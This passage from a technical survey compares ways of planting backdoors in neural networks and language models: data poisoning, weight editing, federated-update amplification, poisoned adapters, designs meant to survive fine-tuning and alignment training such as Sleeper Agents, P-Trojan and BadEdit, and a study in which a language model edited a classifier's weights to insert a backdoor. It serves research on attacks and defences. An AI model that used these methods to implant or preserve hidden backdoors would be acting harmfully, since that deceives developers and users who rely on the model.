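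The attack through random numbers is harder to classify. The supplier changed s, ran the training and delivered a model, without poisoning any examples or editing the model afterwards. For these classifiers, one could reasonably argue that choosing the random numbers amounts to writing weights by hand, because they set the hidden layer's weights, which training never adjusts. But the supplier fixes those weights before training begins and the unmodified training algorithm determines the rest, whereas someone who edits a model directly chooses the changes after training.

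The attack fits Li and colleagues' definition of non-poisoning, but neither of that category's branches, changes to weights and changes to structure, describes it well. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the customer could supply the random numbers, demand a proof that the supplier drew them honestly, or have several servers generate them together. They concede that these remedies help only a customer who is buying computing power to run a standard algorithm. A customer who relies on the supplier's expertise to design the training is much harder to protect.

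### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends a joint model to many participants, such as phones. Each participant trains it on local data and returns new weights, and the server averages the results and repeats the process. The server never sees the local data. If G is the joint model's weights, n the number of participants and Uᵢ the weights that participant i returns, a simple version of the averaging step is

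G′ = G + (1/n) Σ (Uᵢ − G)

A malicious participant can add poisoned examples to the local data and train honestly on them, but averaging the participants' weights then dilutes the effect. The participant can also return weights that no honest training would produce. Suppose there are ten participants, one of the joint model's weights is 2.0, and the attacker wants it to be 2.5. If the other nine return 2.0, the attacker can multiply the desired change of 0.5 by the number of participants and return 7.0, which brings the average to 2.5.

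Gao and colleagues report that model poisoning by one participant in one round was enough to reach a 100% attack success rate immediately, though the rate declined as training continued. They distinguish model poisoning from local data poisoning but put both under collaborative learning. Li and colleagues describe such an attack as amplifying a poisoned gradient, which suggests that the two methods often occur together, with the participant training on poisoned examples and then enlarging the resulting change.

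The two-part division fits federated learning poorly because each participant contributes data, trains the model and supplies the resulting weights. A participant who only poisons local data still sends the server weights, and the server cannot inspect the examples used to train them. If a participant alters the update instead, they have modified weights directly, but those weights are only one contribution to an unfinished model. Researchers have proved that the two methods are equivalent under certain conditions.

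Gao and colleagues describe another variant, by Xie and colleagues, in which each malicious participant trains on only one part of the trigger, such as one of four stickers. The joint model responds to the four stickers together, although no participant's data contains the whole trigger.

The surveys treat federated learning differently. Li and colleagues discuss it in their chapter on poisoning, including an attack they call "model-poisoning". Wu and colleagues class it as a special setting of training-controllable attacks, in which the attacker controls only some participants' data and models. Guo and colleagues leave it out, understandably, since their division into full and partial control of training assumes one trainer.

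### Poisoned adapters

An adapter separates the backdoor from the model it affects. In a common design, it adds the product of two small matrices, P and Q, to one of the model's weight matrices W:

W′ = W + PQ

A supplier can train an adapter's two matrices, P and Q, on poisoned examples and publish only the adapter. The victim downloads a clean base model from another source and combines it with the adapter. Comparing the base model with a trusted copy would show no difference, because its weights, W, are unchanged.

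The supplier produces the adapter by training, but the victim receives a change to the weights. If the adapter's matrices P and Q are a single column and a single row, the adapter has the same form as a rank-one edit. An attacker could calculate such an edit without any training and publish it as an adapter. The victim could not tell from the file format which method the attacker had used.

The question doesn't arise in Zhao and colleagues' survey, which puts trained adapters under parameter-efficient fine-tuning. It also matters who trained the adapter. If an honest developer trains one on a dataset that a stranger has poisoned, the attack is ordinary data poisoning until the developer publishes the adapter. Anyone who downloads it after that has the same file that a malicious supplier's customer would have.

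### The hard cases compared

For each case, the table shows what the attacker changed, who ran the training and what the victim received. The last two columns classify the case by method and by delivery. By method, a case counts as poisoning if the model learned the backdoor from poisoned examples, and as modification if the attacker edited the weights or architecture. By delivery, it counts as poisoning if the victim received a dataset, and as modification if the victim received a model, an adapter or a set of weights.

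| Case | What the attacker changed | Who ran the training | What the victim received | By method | By delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets*, outsourced training | D, sometimes C | The attacker | A model | Poisoning | Modification |
| *BadNets* with strengthened neurons | D, then θ | The attacker | A model | Both | Modification |
| Trojaning Attack | θ, by retraining on generated examples | A third party, then the attacker | A model | Poisoning | Modification |
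| Latent backdoor | θ, by retraining | The attacker, then the victim | A model | Poisoning | Modification |
| Altered loss code | C | The victim | Training code | Poisoning, but only in memory | Neither |
| Chosen order | The order of D, or C | The victim | Genuine examples in a chosen order | Neither | Neither |
| Tampered random numbers | s | The attacker | A model | Neither | Modification |
| Federated learning, poisoned local data | One participant's D | All participants | Weights to average | Poisoning | Modification |
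| Federated learning, altered update | One participant's weights | All participants | Weights to average | Modification, often after poisoning | Modification |
| Poisoned adapter | The adapter's training data | The attacker; a third party for the base model | An adapter | Poisoning | Modification |

An attack fits both categories when the last two columns name different ones, as they do for *BadNets*, the Trojaning Attack, the latent backdoor, poisoned local data and the poisoned adapter. These are central cases in the literature. Most of the overlap disappears if a survey uses one criterion throughout. Classified by method alone, all five are poisoning, and only attacks that combine methods, such as *BadNets* with strengthened neurons, still need two entries.

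Some attacks fit neither category even when the division uses a single criterion. The chosen-order attack fits neither, whether attacks are sorted by method or by delivery. Sorting by method also leaves out tampered random numbers, and sorting by delivery leaves out altered loss code. If only stored examples count as poisoned data, sorting by method leaves out altered loss code too.

The obvious solution is to add a third category for the training procedure, as Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do with "change code". If this category covers the loss calculation, batch sampling and random numbers, it includes all three of these attacks. A defender can also check the training procedure separately from the data and the finished model. The third category largely closes the gap for attacks during training, but backdoors that a compiler inserts after training would still need a fourth.

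The third category, changes to the training procedure, creates new overlaps with data poisoning. *BadNets* used poisoned data, but some of its experiments also needed different training settings. The altered loss code changes the procedure so that the network will train on poisoned examples. Adding more categories cannot stop them from overlapping, because an attacker can change several things at once.

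A survey could settle the overlaps by classifying each attack by the least access needed to carry it out. Wu and colleagues' placements mostly follow such a rule, which puts the *BadNets* recipe under data and the loss attack under the training procedure. The rule works for comparing methods in the abstract, but less well for describing a particular incident, because a supplier who had full control and used a simple recipe would end up in the same category as a stranger who posted a few photographs. A record of incidents could instead list everything the attacker changed, who ran the training, and what the victim received. An attack would then not need a single category, though a survey with a chapter for each category would still have to place each attack in one.

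## Backdoors that survive later training

A downstream user can fine-tune a downloaded model honestly, on clean data, and still end up with a backdoor. The user's training run is

θ_u = Train(A, θ₀, D, C, s, ε)

and every term is clean except the starting weights θ₀, which came from a supplier. A search of the user's data D would find nothing. Nobody edited the finished weights θ_u either, because the user's own training produced them. "Data poisoning" and "direct model modification" both describe something that happened earlier, to θ₀. They explain the user's model only if the backdoor has persistence, meaning that it survives later training by someone else.

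The experiments give little support for the idea that only direct model modification produces backdoors that survive later training. That idea is easy to assume because the best-known attack of this kind is called "weight poisoning".

### An attack built to survive fine-tuning

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, considered an attacker who publishes pretrained weights that a victim then fine-tunes. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training settings, but has the victim's dataset in one version of the attack and only a dataset for a similar task in another. Their main experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards.

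Let L_P be the loss on poisoned examples and L_F the victim's fine-tuning loss. The attacker wants L_P to be low after the victim has finished training, which is hard to arrange directly, so Kurita and colleagues looked at a single step. If the victim takes a small step of size η to reduce L_F, then L_P changes by about

−η ∇L_P · ∇L_F

Suppose η is 0.1, ∇L_F is (1, −1) and ∇L_P is (1, 2). The product of the gradients is 1 − 2 = −1, so the victim's step raises L_P by 0.1 and weakens the backdoor. If ∇L_P were (2, 1) instead, the same step would lower L_P by 0.1 and strengthen the backdoor. The attacker therefore trains on poisoned examples with a penalty for conflict between the gradients:

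L_P + λ max(0, −∇L_P · ∇L_F)

The penalty is zero when the gradients agree, and λ sets its weight. The penalty covers only the victim's first training step, so it provides no guarantee about the thousands of steps that follow.

The other half of the attack edits weights directly. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers called an embedding. Kurita and colleagues used rare strings such as "cf" and "bb" as triggers. For film reviews, they picked ten words strongly associated with positive reviews, averaged their embeddings, and replaced each trigger's embedding with that average. They did this before the poisoned training so that "cf" would already resemble a word of praise when training began.

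The table gives the attack success rate after the victim's clean fine-tuning, for three ways of preparing the weights.

| Task and attacker's data | *BadNets* recipe | With the penalty | With penalty and new embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, victim's dataset | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Film reviews, different dataset | 14.5% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Toxic comments, victim's dataset | 99.2% | 100% | 100% |
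| Toxic comments, different dataset | 74.2% | 80.4% | 96.7% |
| Spam, victim's dataset | 97.1% | 0.4% | 57.8% |
| Spam, different dataset | 97.3% | 24.5% | 60.5% |

The *BadNets* recipe looks best on spam, but it made the filter much worse at classifying ordinary emails. On those emails, the filter scored 41.0 on a combined measure of precision and recall, compared with 99.0 for a clean model. The full attack scored 98.8 with the victim's dataset and 68.8 without it.

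Backdoors from ordinary poisoned training often survived this fine-tuning without any special design. The attacks differed more when the victim used a learning rate two and a half times higher and batches a quarter of the size. Under those settings, the *BadNets* recipe fell to 39.5% on film reviews with the victim's dataset, while the full attack kept 63.1%.

Kurita and colleagues also tested parts of the attack under these harsher settings. Replacing the embeddings without poisoned training gave 38.6%, almost the same as poisoned training alone. Adding the new embeddings to ordinary poisoned training gave 50.7%, and replacing them after the penalised training gave only 34.9%. The full attack therefore needs the edit and the poisoned training, in that order. In the training formula, the attacker first changes the weights by hand, then changes the data D and the loss calculation in C.

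### What "weight poisoning" refers to

Later papers disagree about which side of the division this attack belongs on. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (Cui, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists it as weight editing, alongside BadEdit. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) counts it among the forerunners of weight editing. *Plato's Form* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats it as data poisoning and contrasts it with BadEdit. The paper also calls the attack clean-label, which seems to be a mistake, since the attacker trains the model to assign the wrong label to inputs that contain the trigger.

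The term "weight poisoning" is also used inconsistently. Kurita and colleagues apply it to *BadNets* as well. In the BadEdit paper, Li, Li and colleagues define it as changing a model's weights by fine-tuning on a poisoned dataset, yet they list it as an alternative to data poisoning. Reese and colleagues use it for the category they contrast with data poisoning. A reader can safely infer from the term only that the victim received weights containing a backdoor.

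### Poisoned pretraining data after alignment

A backdoor that an outsider plants by poisoning web pages must survive at least two training runs to reach a chatbot's users. The developer first pretrains a model on the pages, then trains it to be helpful and to refuse harmful requests, a stage called alignment training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether a backdoor could last through both. They pretrained models with 604 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million (0.1%) were poisoned. They then fine-tuned the models on good answers and on pairs of better and worse answers. The poisoned documents imitated chats, but in different formats from the one the developer later used.

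One backdoor, which made the model write gibberish, survived alignment and worked on up to 100% of prompts. Zhang and colleagues also lowered the poisoning rate for this backdoor and still found a clear effect at 0.001%, or about a million tokens. Another backdoor made the model repeat its prompt, which might contain confidential instructions. In models with more than a billion weights, it leaked more than a handwritten extraction attack did on clean models. Zhang and colleagues count an attack as persistent if it has any measurable effect after alignment, which is a fairly weak standard.

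A third backdoor, meant to make the model comply with harmful requests, did not measurably persist, but it isn't clear that alignment removed it. Souly and colleagues point out that a model that has only been pretrained will continue a harmful text anyway, so nobody can measure such a backdoor before alignment. Zhang and colleagues noticed that the trigger often made the aligned models produce incoherent text. They suggest that their models, which saw only about 5% of the usual training data, may have been too weak to learn the whole behaviour.

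Souly and colleagues avoided this problem by using a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German, which they could measure at every stage. They inserted it into Pythia, an open language model with 6.9 billion weights, by resuming its pretraining with some poisoned data. The attack success rate was close to 100% at first and declined slowly over at least 1,700 steps of clean pretraining. They then simulated alignment by teaching the model to answer German questions in English, and the rate fell almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had acquired the same backdoor through fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%.

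These results suggest that later training removes a backdoor more easily when the training targets the hidden behaviour itself. Safety training teaches models not to comply with harmful requests, and the simulated alignment taught them when not to write German. Ordinary alignment has less to correct in a model that writes gibberish only after a trigger, because the model otherwise answers normally. There are exceptions, such as the agent backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted in pretraining data, which still worked after the developer's clean training.

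### *Sleeper Agents* and the supplier's position

The best-known exception is *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned models from Anthropic's Claude family on poisoned examples that taught them, for instance, to insert vulnerabilities into code when a trigger was present. They then gave the models standard safety training. The backdoors survived, particularly in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Souly and colleagues note that fine-tuning on clean answers was the most effective of the countermeasures, especially for smaller models.

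Zhang and colleagues object that this attack happens entirely after pretraining and uses large amounts of malicious data, and they question whether a real attacker would have access at that point. The objection is strong if the attacker can only post text on the web, but a supplier who fine-tunes a model and releases it for others to align does have that access. *Sleeper Agents* is therefore better evidence about supplier-side training than about poisoned web pages, and it fits the two-part division as awkwardly as *BadNets* does.

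### Edited weights after clean fine-tuning

Li, Li and colleagues tested whether BadEdit, which writes a backdoor into a few layers without fine-tuning, would survive a user's fine-tuning on the whole clean dataset for the task. In GPT-2-XL, the attack success rate stayed at 100% on film reviews and 99.91% on news. In GPT-J, it fell from 100% to 89.34% on film reviews and 85.13% on news. For a backdoor affecting opinions on a topic, training on general instructions lowered the success rate from about 96% to 82.50% in GPT-2-XL and from about 97% to 84.39% in GPT-J.

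Backdoors from poisoned training did much worse in the same test. On film reviews, the success rate of the *BadNets* method fell from 73.65% to 22.17% in GPT-2-XL and from 95.02% to zero in GPT-J. But Li, Li and colleagues had given it only the 15 examples that BadEdit needs. A fairer comparison would start from the versions they trained on all 67,349 reviews, which worked more than 99% of the time before clean fine-tuning.

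Cui and colleagues come closer to a fair comparison. They put backdoors into small models by poisoned training and by BadEdit, then fine-tuned every model on clean film reviews, and then on mathematics and programming with some clean reviews mixed in. One of the poisoned-training methods was their own, P-Trojan, which searches for trigger words that make the gradients of the poisoned and clean tasks point in nearly the same direction, then trains on poisoned data in the usual way. P-Trojan adjusts the trigger to avoid conflict between the two tasks, whereas Kurita and colleagues kept the trigger fixed and adjusted the weights. The "loss-optimised trigger" in the table comes from a similar search that only makes the backdoor easy to learn.

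| Attack | Model | At release | After clean reviews | After maths and programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* recipe | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| *BadNets* recipe | LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| Loss-optimised trigger | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| P-Trojan | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
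| BadEdit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| BadEdit | LLaMA3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |

The most and the least persistent backdoors in this table both came from training on poisoned data. BadEdit's success rate hardly changed, but it was only about half to begin with. Cui and colleagues measure persistence as the final attack success rate divided by the initial one, so BadEdit gets a nearly perfect score even though it often fails. The ratio is not very informative unless the initial rate is reported with it.

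All of these models have 1.5 billion weights or fewer, so the results may not carry over to the largest current models. Tanveer tried to insert hidden outputs into open models with up to 31.3 billion weights. Changing about 0.0002% of the weights was enough in Phi-2, which has 2.78 billion. But Tanveer cautions that persistence through later fine-tuning "must be evaluated rather than assumed".

### Why some backdoors last

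The oldest explanation for why backdoors survive fine-tuning is that their triggers are rare. If a word does not occur in a batch of fine-tuning text, the gradient for its embedding is zero and the embedding stays as the attacker left it. Kurita and colleagues chose rare strings for this reason, and expected fine-tuning to overwrite a common trigger such as "the". Company names such as Airbnb and Nvidia worked as well as the rare strings in film reviews, with an attack success rate of 100%.

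However, a rare trigger does not guarantee that a backdoor survives fine-tuning. The trigger's embedding passes through layers that process all text, and fine-tuning changes those layers. When Kurita and colleagues raised only the learning rate, the attack success rate fell from 100% to 65.0% with the same rare triggers. Souly and colleagues removed the German backdoor through simulated alignment that never used the trigger.

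The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports Cao and colleagues' explanation for failures of this kind. When a short trigger accompanies a harmful request, the model's intermediate layers still mostly represent the request. Safety training on ordinary harmful requests therefore changes the same pathway that the backdoor uses. Cao and colleagues proposed using whole sentences as triggers so that the trigger would dominate the model's internal state, but people are more likely to notice a long trigger. The survey concludes that simple realignment can remove the backdoors from all three kinds of fine-tuning attack it discusses, a broader claim than the results in *Sleeper Agents* support.

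Another explanation is that later training changes some layers very little. Users sometimes freeze part of a model, and even when they don't, fine-tuning often changes early layers less than late ones. Cui and colleagues found some evidence for this. When they trained all the weights of a P-Trojan model on mathematics and programming alone, the attack success rate fell to 67%, but it stayed at 100% when they froze part of the model.

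But mixing clean film reviews back into the training also kept it at 100%, even though every weight could change. Accuracy on clean reviews was 80.83% in the run where the backdoor weakened, and 94.95% and 87.79% in the two where it did not. The backdoor seems to have lasted as long as the model kept the ability it was attached to, and freezing layers is only one way to keep that ability. A further difficulty is that when Chen and colleagues compared backdoored models with clean counterparts, the weight changes typical of backdoors were most pronounced in the deeper layers, where fine-tuning would usually be expected to do more damage.

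Agreement between gradients has the best experimental support, because two groups deliberately increased it and got more persistent backdoors. In one of Cui and colleagues' comparisons, the similarity between the clean and poisoned gradients was 0.20 for an ordinary trigger and 0.60 for P-Trojan, where 1 means they point in the same direction. After clean fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor worked 70% of the time and P-Trojan 100%. A backdoor whose gradients agree with those of one task can still weaken when the model is trained on another, as the fall to 67% shows.

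### Whether persistence belongs to one side

A later training run starts from A and θ₀, regardless of how they were produced. If two attackers produced the same weights by different methods, their backdoors would therefore be equally persistent. The method can affect persistence only because it tends to produce certain kinds of weights, or because it gives the attacker the access needed to design for persistence.

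In results so far, how well backdoors survive later training varies more within each category than between the two. Some backdoors created by poisoned training vanished completely, while others did not weaken at all. In the harsher test by Kurita and colleagues, an edit alone and poisoned training alone did about equally well when the attacker had the victim's dataset, but the edit did better with other datasets (30% to 33%, against 10% to 26%). Backdoors created by direct modification vary even more. One built into the architecture with no trainable weights can survive complete retraining, but resetting the weights removes a hand-edited backdoor just as it removes a trained one.

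The attacker's access explains some of this variation better than whether the attack changes the data or the model. Kurita and colleagues and Cui and colleagues both used the model's gradients to make their backdoors last. A supplier has those gradients, while an outsider who posts documents would have to estimate them on another model. However, the gibberish backdoor in Zhang and colleagues' experiments survived even though the attacker was an outsider who knew nothing about the model or its alignment training.

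It therefore seems better to record persistence as a separate property, along with the later training it was measured after. The attack by Kurita and colleagues kept a success rate of 100% or 63.1% on the same film reviews, depending on the victim's settings. A single score may not rank backdoors consistently either. Souly and colleagues mixed poisoned data into pretraining in three ways, and all three gave nearly perfect attack success rates at first. Under clean training, one backdoor declined faster than another but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

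A matched experiment could settle whether the insertion route itself affects a backdoor's survival. Researchers would insert the same hidden behaviour, with the same trigger, into copies of one model, using poisoned training for some and editing for others. Both methods would change only the same layers, and the backdoors would have to start with equal attack success rates. *BadEdit*'s comparison lacked equal starting rates, and Zhang and colleagues could not measure a starting rate for their harmful-request backdoor. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a more suitable starting point for current models. Poisoning 90 of 4,500 refusal examples (2%) gave an attack success rate above 90% before alignment training began. The study also considers attackers who poison the alignment data. A matched experiment would have to exclude these attacks, because a backdoor reinforced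 with new poisoned data has not survived on its own.

Every copy would then go through the same clean training, at several learning rates and with several random seeds. If the edited backdoors consistently outlasted the trained ones, or the reverse, persistence would depend partly on how the backdoor was inserted. If the difference disappeared once the trigger, the layers and the initial success rate were equal, those features would explain it without the division between data poisoning and direct model modification.

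## Whether the two routes can produce the same model

An attacker who can write a model's weights can give it any weights that data poisoning could produce, by training a private copy on poisoned examples and replacing the original weights with the copy's. This is supplier-side training rather than direct model modification, but it needs the same write access, plus the data and computing power for a training run. The main exception is an attacker who can flip only a few bits in a running model's memory and so cannot replace all of its weights.

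An outsider who poisons data chooses only D_p, and there may be weights that direct modification can produce but that no choice of D_p would lead an honest trainer to. Poisoning cannot produce architecture backdoors, because training never changes A. Whether it can produce a given set of weights depends on the loss function, how many poisoned examples the attacker can add, and how extreme those examples can be.

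### Moving a single weight

Consider a model with one weight, w, that predicts y as wx. Least squares picks the w with the smallest sum of squared errors, which is

w = Σxy / Σx²

Suppose both sums are 100 for the clean data, so w = 1. The attacker wants w = 2 and can add points, but the trainer rejects any point whose y is above 10 or below −10. Eight points at x = 2.5 and y = 10 are enough. Each adds 25 to Σxy and 6.25 to Σx², so the new weight is

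(100 + 8 × 25) / (100 + 8 × 6.25) = 300/150 = 2

More generally, adding n copies of a point (x, y) gives the weight w if

n · x(y − wx) = 100(w − 1)

For a target w above 1, the poisoning attacker needs the fewest points when x(y − wx) is as large as possible. Its maximum is 25/w, at y = 10 and x = 5/w, so n is about 4w(w − 1). This comes to 3 points for w = 1.5, 24 for w = 3 and 360 for w = 10. An attacker with write access can reach the same weights here by changing one number, whatever the target.

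Lowering w can take much less poisoned data. A single point at x = 10 and y = 0 doubles Σx² without changing Σxy, which halves w.

If the trainer does not limit y, one poisoned point is enough to reach any target. *The poison of dimensionality* (Hoang, 2024) proves this for linear regression with any number of weights. In the example, Hoang's construction gives the point x = −100, y = −201, and the new weight is 20,200/10,100 = 2. An inspector would easily spot this point because its x² is 10,000, while the x² values of all the clean points add up to 100.

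A trainer can limit the influence of extreme points by shortening any gradient above a fixed length before averaging. Hoang proves that this does not protect linear regression if the model has enough weights, at least when the honest inputs are spread evenly in all directions. With H honest and P poisoned examples, about 169(H/P)² weights are enough for the attacker to make training stop at any model they choose. At one poisoned example per 100 honest ones, that is about 1.7 million weights. The attack works because, in so many dimensions, the honest gradients point in mostly unrelated directions and largely cancel out, while the attacker can line up all the poisoned ones.

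### Weights that poisoned data cannot reach

Least squares is unusually easy to manipulate because an extreme point can have an unlimited effect. Many classifiers use losses that do not allow this. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, call a set of target weights "poisoning reachable" if some poisoned examples make the total gradient zero at those weights:

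(1 − α) g_clean + α g_poison = 0

Here α is the poisoning rate, and g_clean and g_poison are the average gradients of the clean and poisoned examples at the target. The poisoned examples have to cancel the effect of the clean ones.

This can fail with logistic regression, a simple classifier. With one weight and labels of 1 or −1, its loss on an example is log(1 + e^(−wxy)). Suppose every clean example has x = 1 and the label 1, and the attacker wants w = −1, which misclassifies them all. At w = −1, each clean example has a gradient of −0.73. The best poisoned example has x = 1.28 and the label −1, and its gradient is only 0.28. A larger x does not help, because the target model already classifies such an example confidently and the loss there is nearly flat. The attacker therefore needs at least about 2.6 poisoned examples to cancel the gradient of each clean one, whichever examples they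 choose.

Lu and colleagues prove a general version of this threshold for logistic regression. Their result contradicts Hoang's claim that a single point is also enough for logistic regression. The point used in Hoang's proof does not have the gradient that the proof requires.

Trainers often add a penalty to discourage large weights, and this can make some weights impossible to reach with any training data. Suppose a logistic model has a weight w on an input x that lies between −1 and 1, and the trainer adds 0.05w² to the average logistic loss. The gradient of the average loss with respect to w is never larger than 1 in magnitude, while the gradient of the penalty is 0.1w, so the two cannot cancel if w is above 10. Someone who edits the weight directly can still set it above 10.

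*Model-Targeted Poisoning Attacks with Provable Convergence* (Suya, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2020) gives a method for approaching any target model that some dataset could produce. The method is for convex models, whose loss has no false minima in which training could get stuck. The attacker trains a model on the current data, finds the example on which that model's loss exceeds the target's by the most, adds it to the data and repeats. Suya and colleagues prove that the trained model gets ever closer to the target, provided that the trainer uses a suitable penalty. They also derive a minimum number of poisoning examples. With fewer, some other model would always fit the data better than the target does.

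The number of poisoned points needed varies greatly with the target model. Suya and colleagues needed 32 points, added to 1,800 clean ones, to approach a target that misclassified about 10% of photographs of dogs and fish. They needed 6,192 points, added to 13,007 clean ones, for a classifier of the digits 1 and 7 with a target error of about 15%. The minimum was 15 in the first case and 4,904 in the second, so even a better method would have needed thousands of points for the second attack.

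For neural networks, exceeding Lu and colleagues' threshold is necessary but may not be sufficient. To test how close poisoning could come in practice, they directly overwrote the weights of several image classifiers to lower their accuracy. They then searched for poisoned images whose gradients would cancel those of the clean images at the overwritten weights, and retrained each network on the clean and poisoned images together.

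| Network and images | Direct overwriting | 3 poisoned per 100 clean | Equal numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 24.78 | 9.55 | 23.80 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 21.69 | 13.73 | 18.33 |
| ResNet-34, TinyImageNet | 24.77 | 13.22 | 20.15 |

The table gives the fall in accuracy in percentage points. Poisoning came close to matching direct overwriting only when there were about as many poisoned images as clean ones. Even these results somewhat overstate the effect of poisoning, because the poisoned images could have pixel values outside the normal range. When Lu and colleagues kept the values within that range, the small network's accuracy with equal numbers of poisoned and clean images fell by 13.32 points instead of 23.80. A similar fall in accuracy also does not show that the weights were the same.

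These large numbers apply to Lu and colleagues' goal of reaching one particular set of weights. A backdoor attacker can accept any weights that give the hidden behaviour and normal clean accuracy, and a network with millions of weights has a great many such settings. The numbers are therefore compatible with Souly and colleagues' result, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) applies the same threshold to the narrower goal of changing a model's answer on one chosen input, and calculates a minimum poisoning budget for each input and set of target weights.

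### Turning false gradients into data

A malicious participant in federated learning can poison local data or send a false update. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that, in one setting, sending a false update is no more powerful than poisoning data, even though the participant can choose any numbers for the update.

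The setting is personalised federated learning, in which each participant n has a model θₙ of their own and all of them share a joint model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

The first sum measures how badly each participant's model fits their own data, and the second penalises the distance between each of these models and the joint one. The theorem states that a participant can bring the joint model to a chosen target by sending false gradients if and only if, for any margin of error, some local dataset would bring it within that margin. It assumes that:

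- every participant's loss is convex
- the learning rate is constant
- the false gradients settle down to a fixed value
- R is one of three standard measures of distance
- a participant who provides enough honest data gets back a model arbitrarily close to the one that labelled it

The proof converts the false gradients into a false local model, then converts that model into data. Suppose R is the squared distance, which makes the joint model the average of the participants' models. Each model has one weight, and ten honest participants have so much data that their weights stay close to 1. To make the joint weight 2, the attacker needs a local weight of 12, because (10 × 1 + 12)/11 = 2. The attacker therefore makes up examples that follow y = 12x and trains on them honestly. By the last assumption, enough of these examples will give a weight close to 12.

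The theorem guarantees that a suitable dataset exists, but that dataset may be large or conspicuous. For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues show that one data point can be enough, but its input has to grow in proportion to the number of participants and its label with the square of that number. They note that basic outlier detection could flag it. In an experiment on MNIST, 2,000 poisoned images were enough, against 60,000 honest ones, to make the joint model classify each digit as the next one up, with 9 becoming 0. Many of the poisoned images had impossible pixel values, and an attack using valid images needed far more of them.

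The theorem also leaves out most deep networks. Its last assumption requires the data to determine a single set of weights, but swapping two neurons along with their connections changes the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Farhadkhani and colleagues say the theory essentially applies if the participants train only the last layer and the earlier layers are fixed. The attacker must then be able to make inputs that produce any chosen internal state.

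Even where poisoning can produce the same models, it may do less harm by other measures. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) proves that, for some data, false gradients can make a model generalise strictly worse than any data poisoning can.

For deep networks, the evidence is experimental. In *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (2024), Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier calculated a harmful gradient at each training step and then searched for images that would produce nearly the same one. This resembles the chosen-order attack by Shumailov and colleagues, except that the attacker makes new images instead of choosing among genuine ones. Often no exact match exists, because a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 numbers to adjust, while the gradient has one for every weight in the network.

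Bouaziz and colleagues trained a convolutional network with two algorithms, plain gradient descent and Adam, which is a more common choice for large networks. When 1% of each batch was malicious, false gradients reduced the network's accuracy to about 10%, no better than guessing, under both algorithms. When the attack used poisoned images instead of false gradients, training broke down in three of four runs under gradient descent. It never broke down under Adam, although higher shares of poisoned images slowed training considerably.

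Bouaziz and colleagues were trying to ruin the model rather than plant a backdoor. Their attacker sees the current weights at every step and makes new images in response, which a stranger posting photographs online cannot do. The experiment therefore shows what data can do to a deep network when the attacker has an insider's access to the training run.

### The same backdoor by both routes

Wang, Lu and Li (2026), in *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, put the same backdoor into three cleanly trained classifiers by both routes. They fine-tuned one copy of each classifier on poisoned examples. For a second copy, they gave GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI, the weights and a plain description of the backdoor, and asked it to edit the weights. The language model had no examples of the task, could not run the classifier and could not calculate gradients.

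The first classifier was Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model that sorted news articles by topic. The trigger was the word "flag" at the end of an article, and the attacker wanted the model to answer "Sports" when it appeared. For the two image classifiers, the trigger was a white patch in the lower right corner.

| Classifier | Training or edit | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Weights changed |
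|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news | Clean fine-tuning | 0.94% | 94.79% | Over 99.99% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news | Poisoned fine-tuning | 100% | 94.02% | 99.84% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, news | Direct editing | 100% | 94.50% | 0.02% |
| Small network, MNIST | Clean training | 0.58% | 94.99% | 90.26% |
| Small network, MNIST | Poisoned fine-tuning | 99.82% | 95.19% | 91.33% |
| Small network, MNIST | Direct editing | 100% | 94.99% | Under 0.01% (6 weights) |
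| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Clean training | 1.29% | 91.96% | 100% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Poisoned fine-tuning | 94.58% | 90.67% | Over 99.99% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Direct editing | 100% | 90.53% | 0.75% |

The two backdoored versions of each classifier behaved almost alike on these tests, but their weights departed from the clean model's in very different ways. On the news task, poisoned fine-tuning changed about 493 million weights and the edit changed 119,300.

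A change to nearly every weight is not a sign of poisoning, because the clean rows also show one. Training adjusts every weight whose gradient is not zero, whether or not any example is poisoned. The clean rows are an imperfect control because they give changes relative to an earlier model, while the other rows give changes relative to the clean model. Fine-tuning the clean model again on clean data would have been a closer control, but it would probably have changed nearly every weight too.

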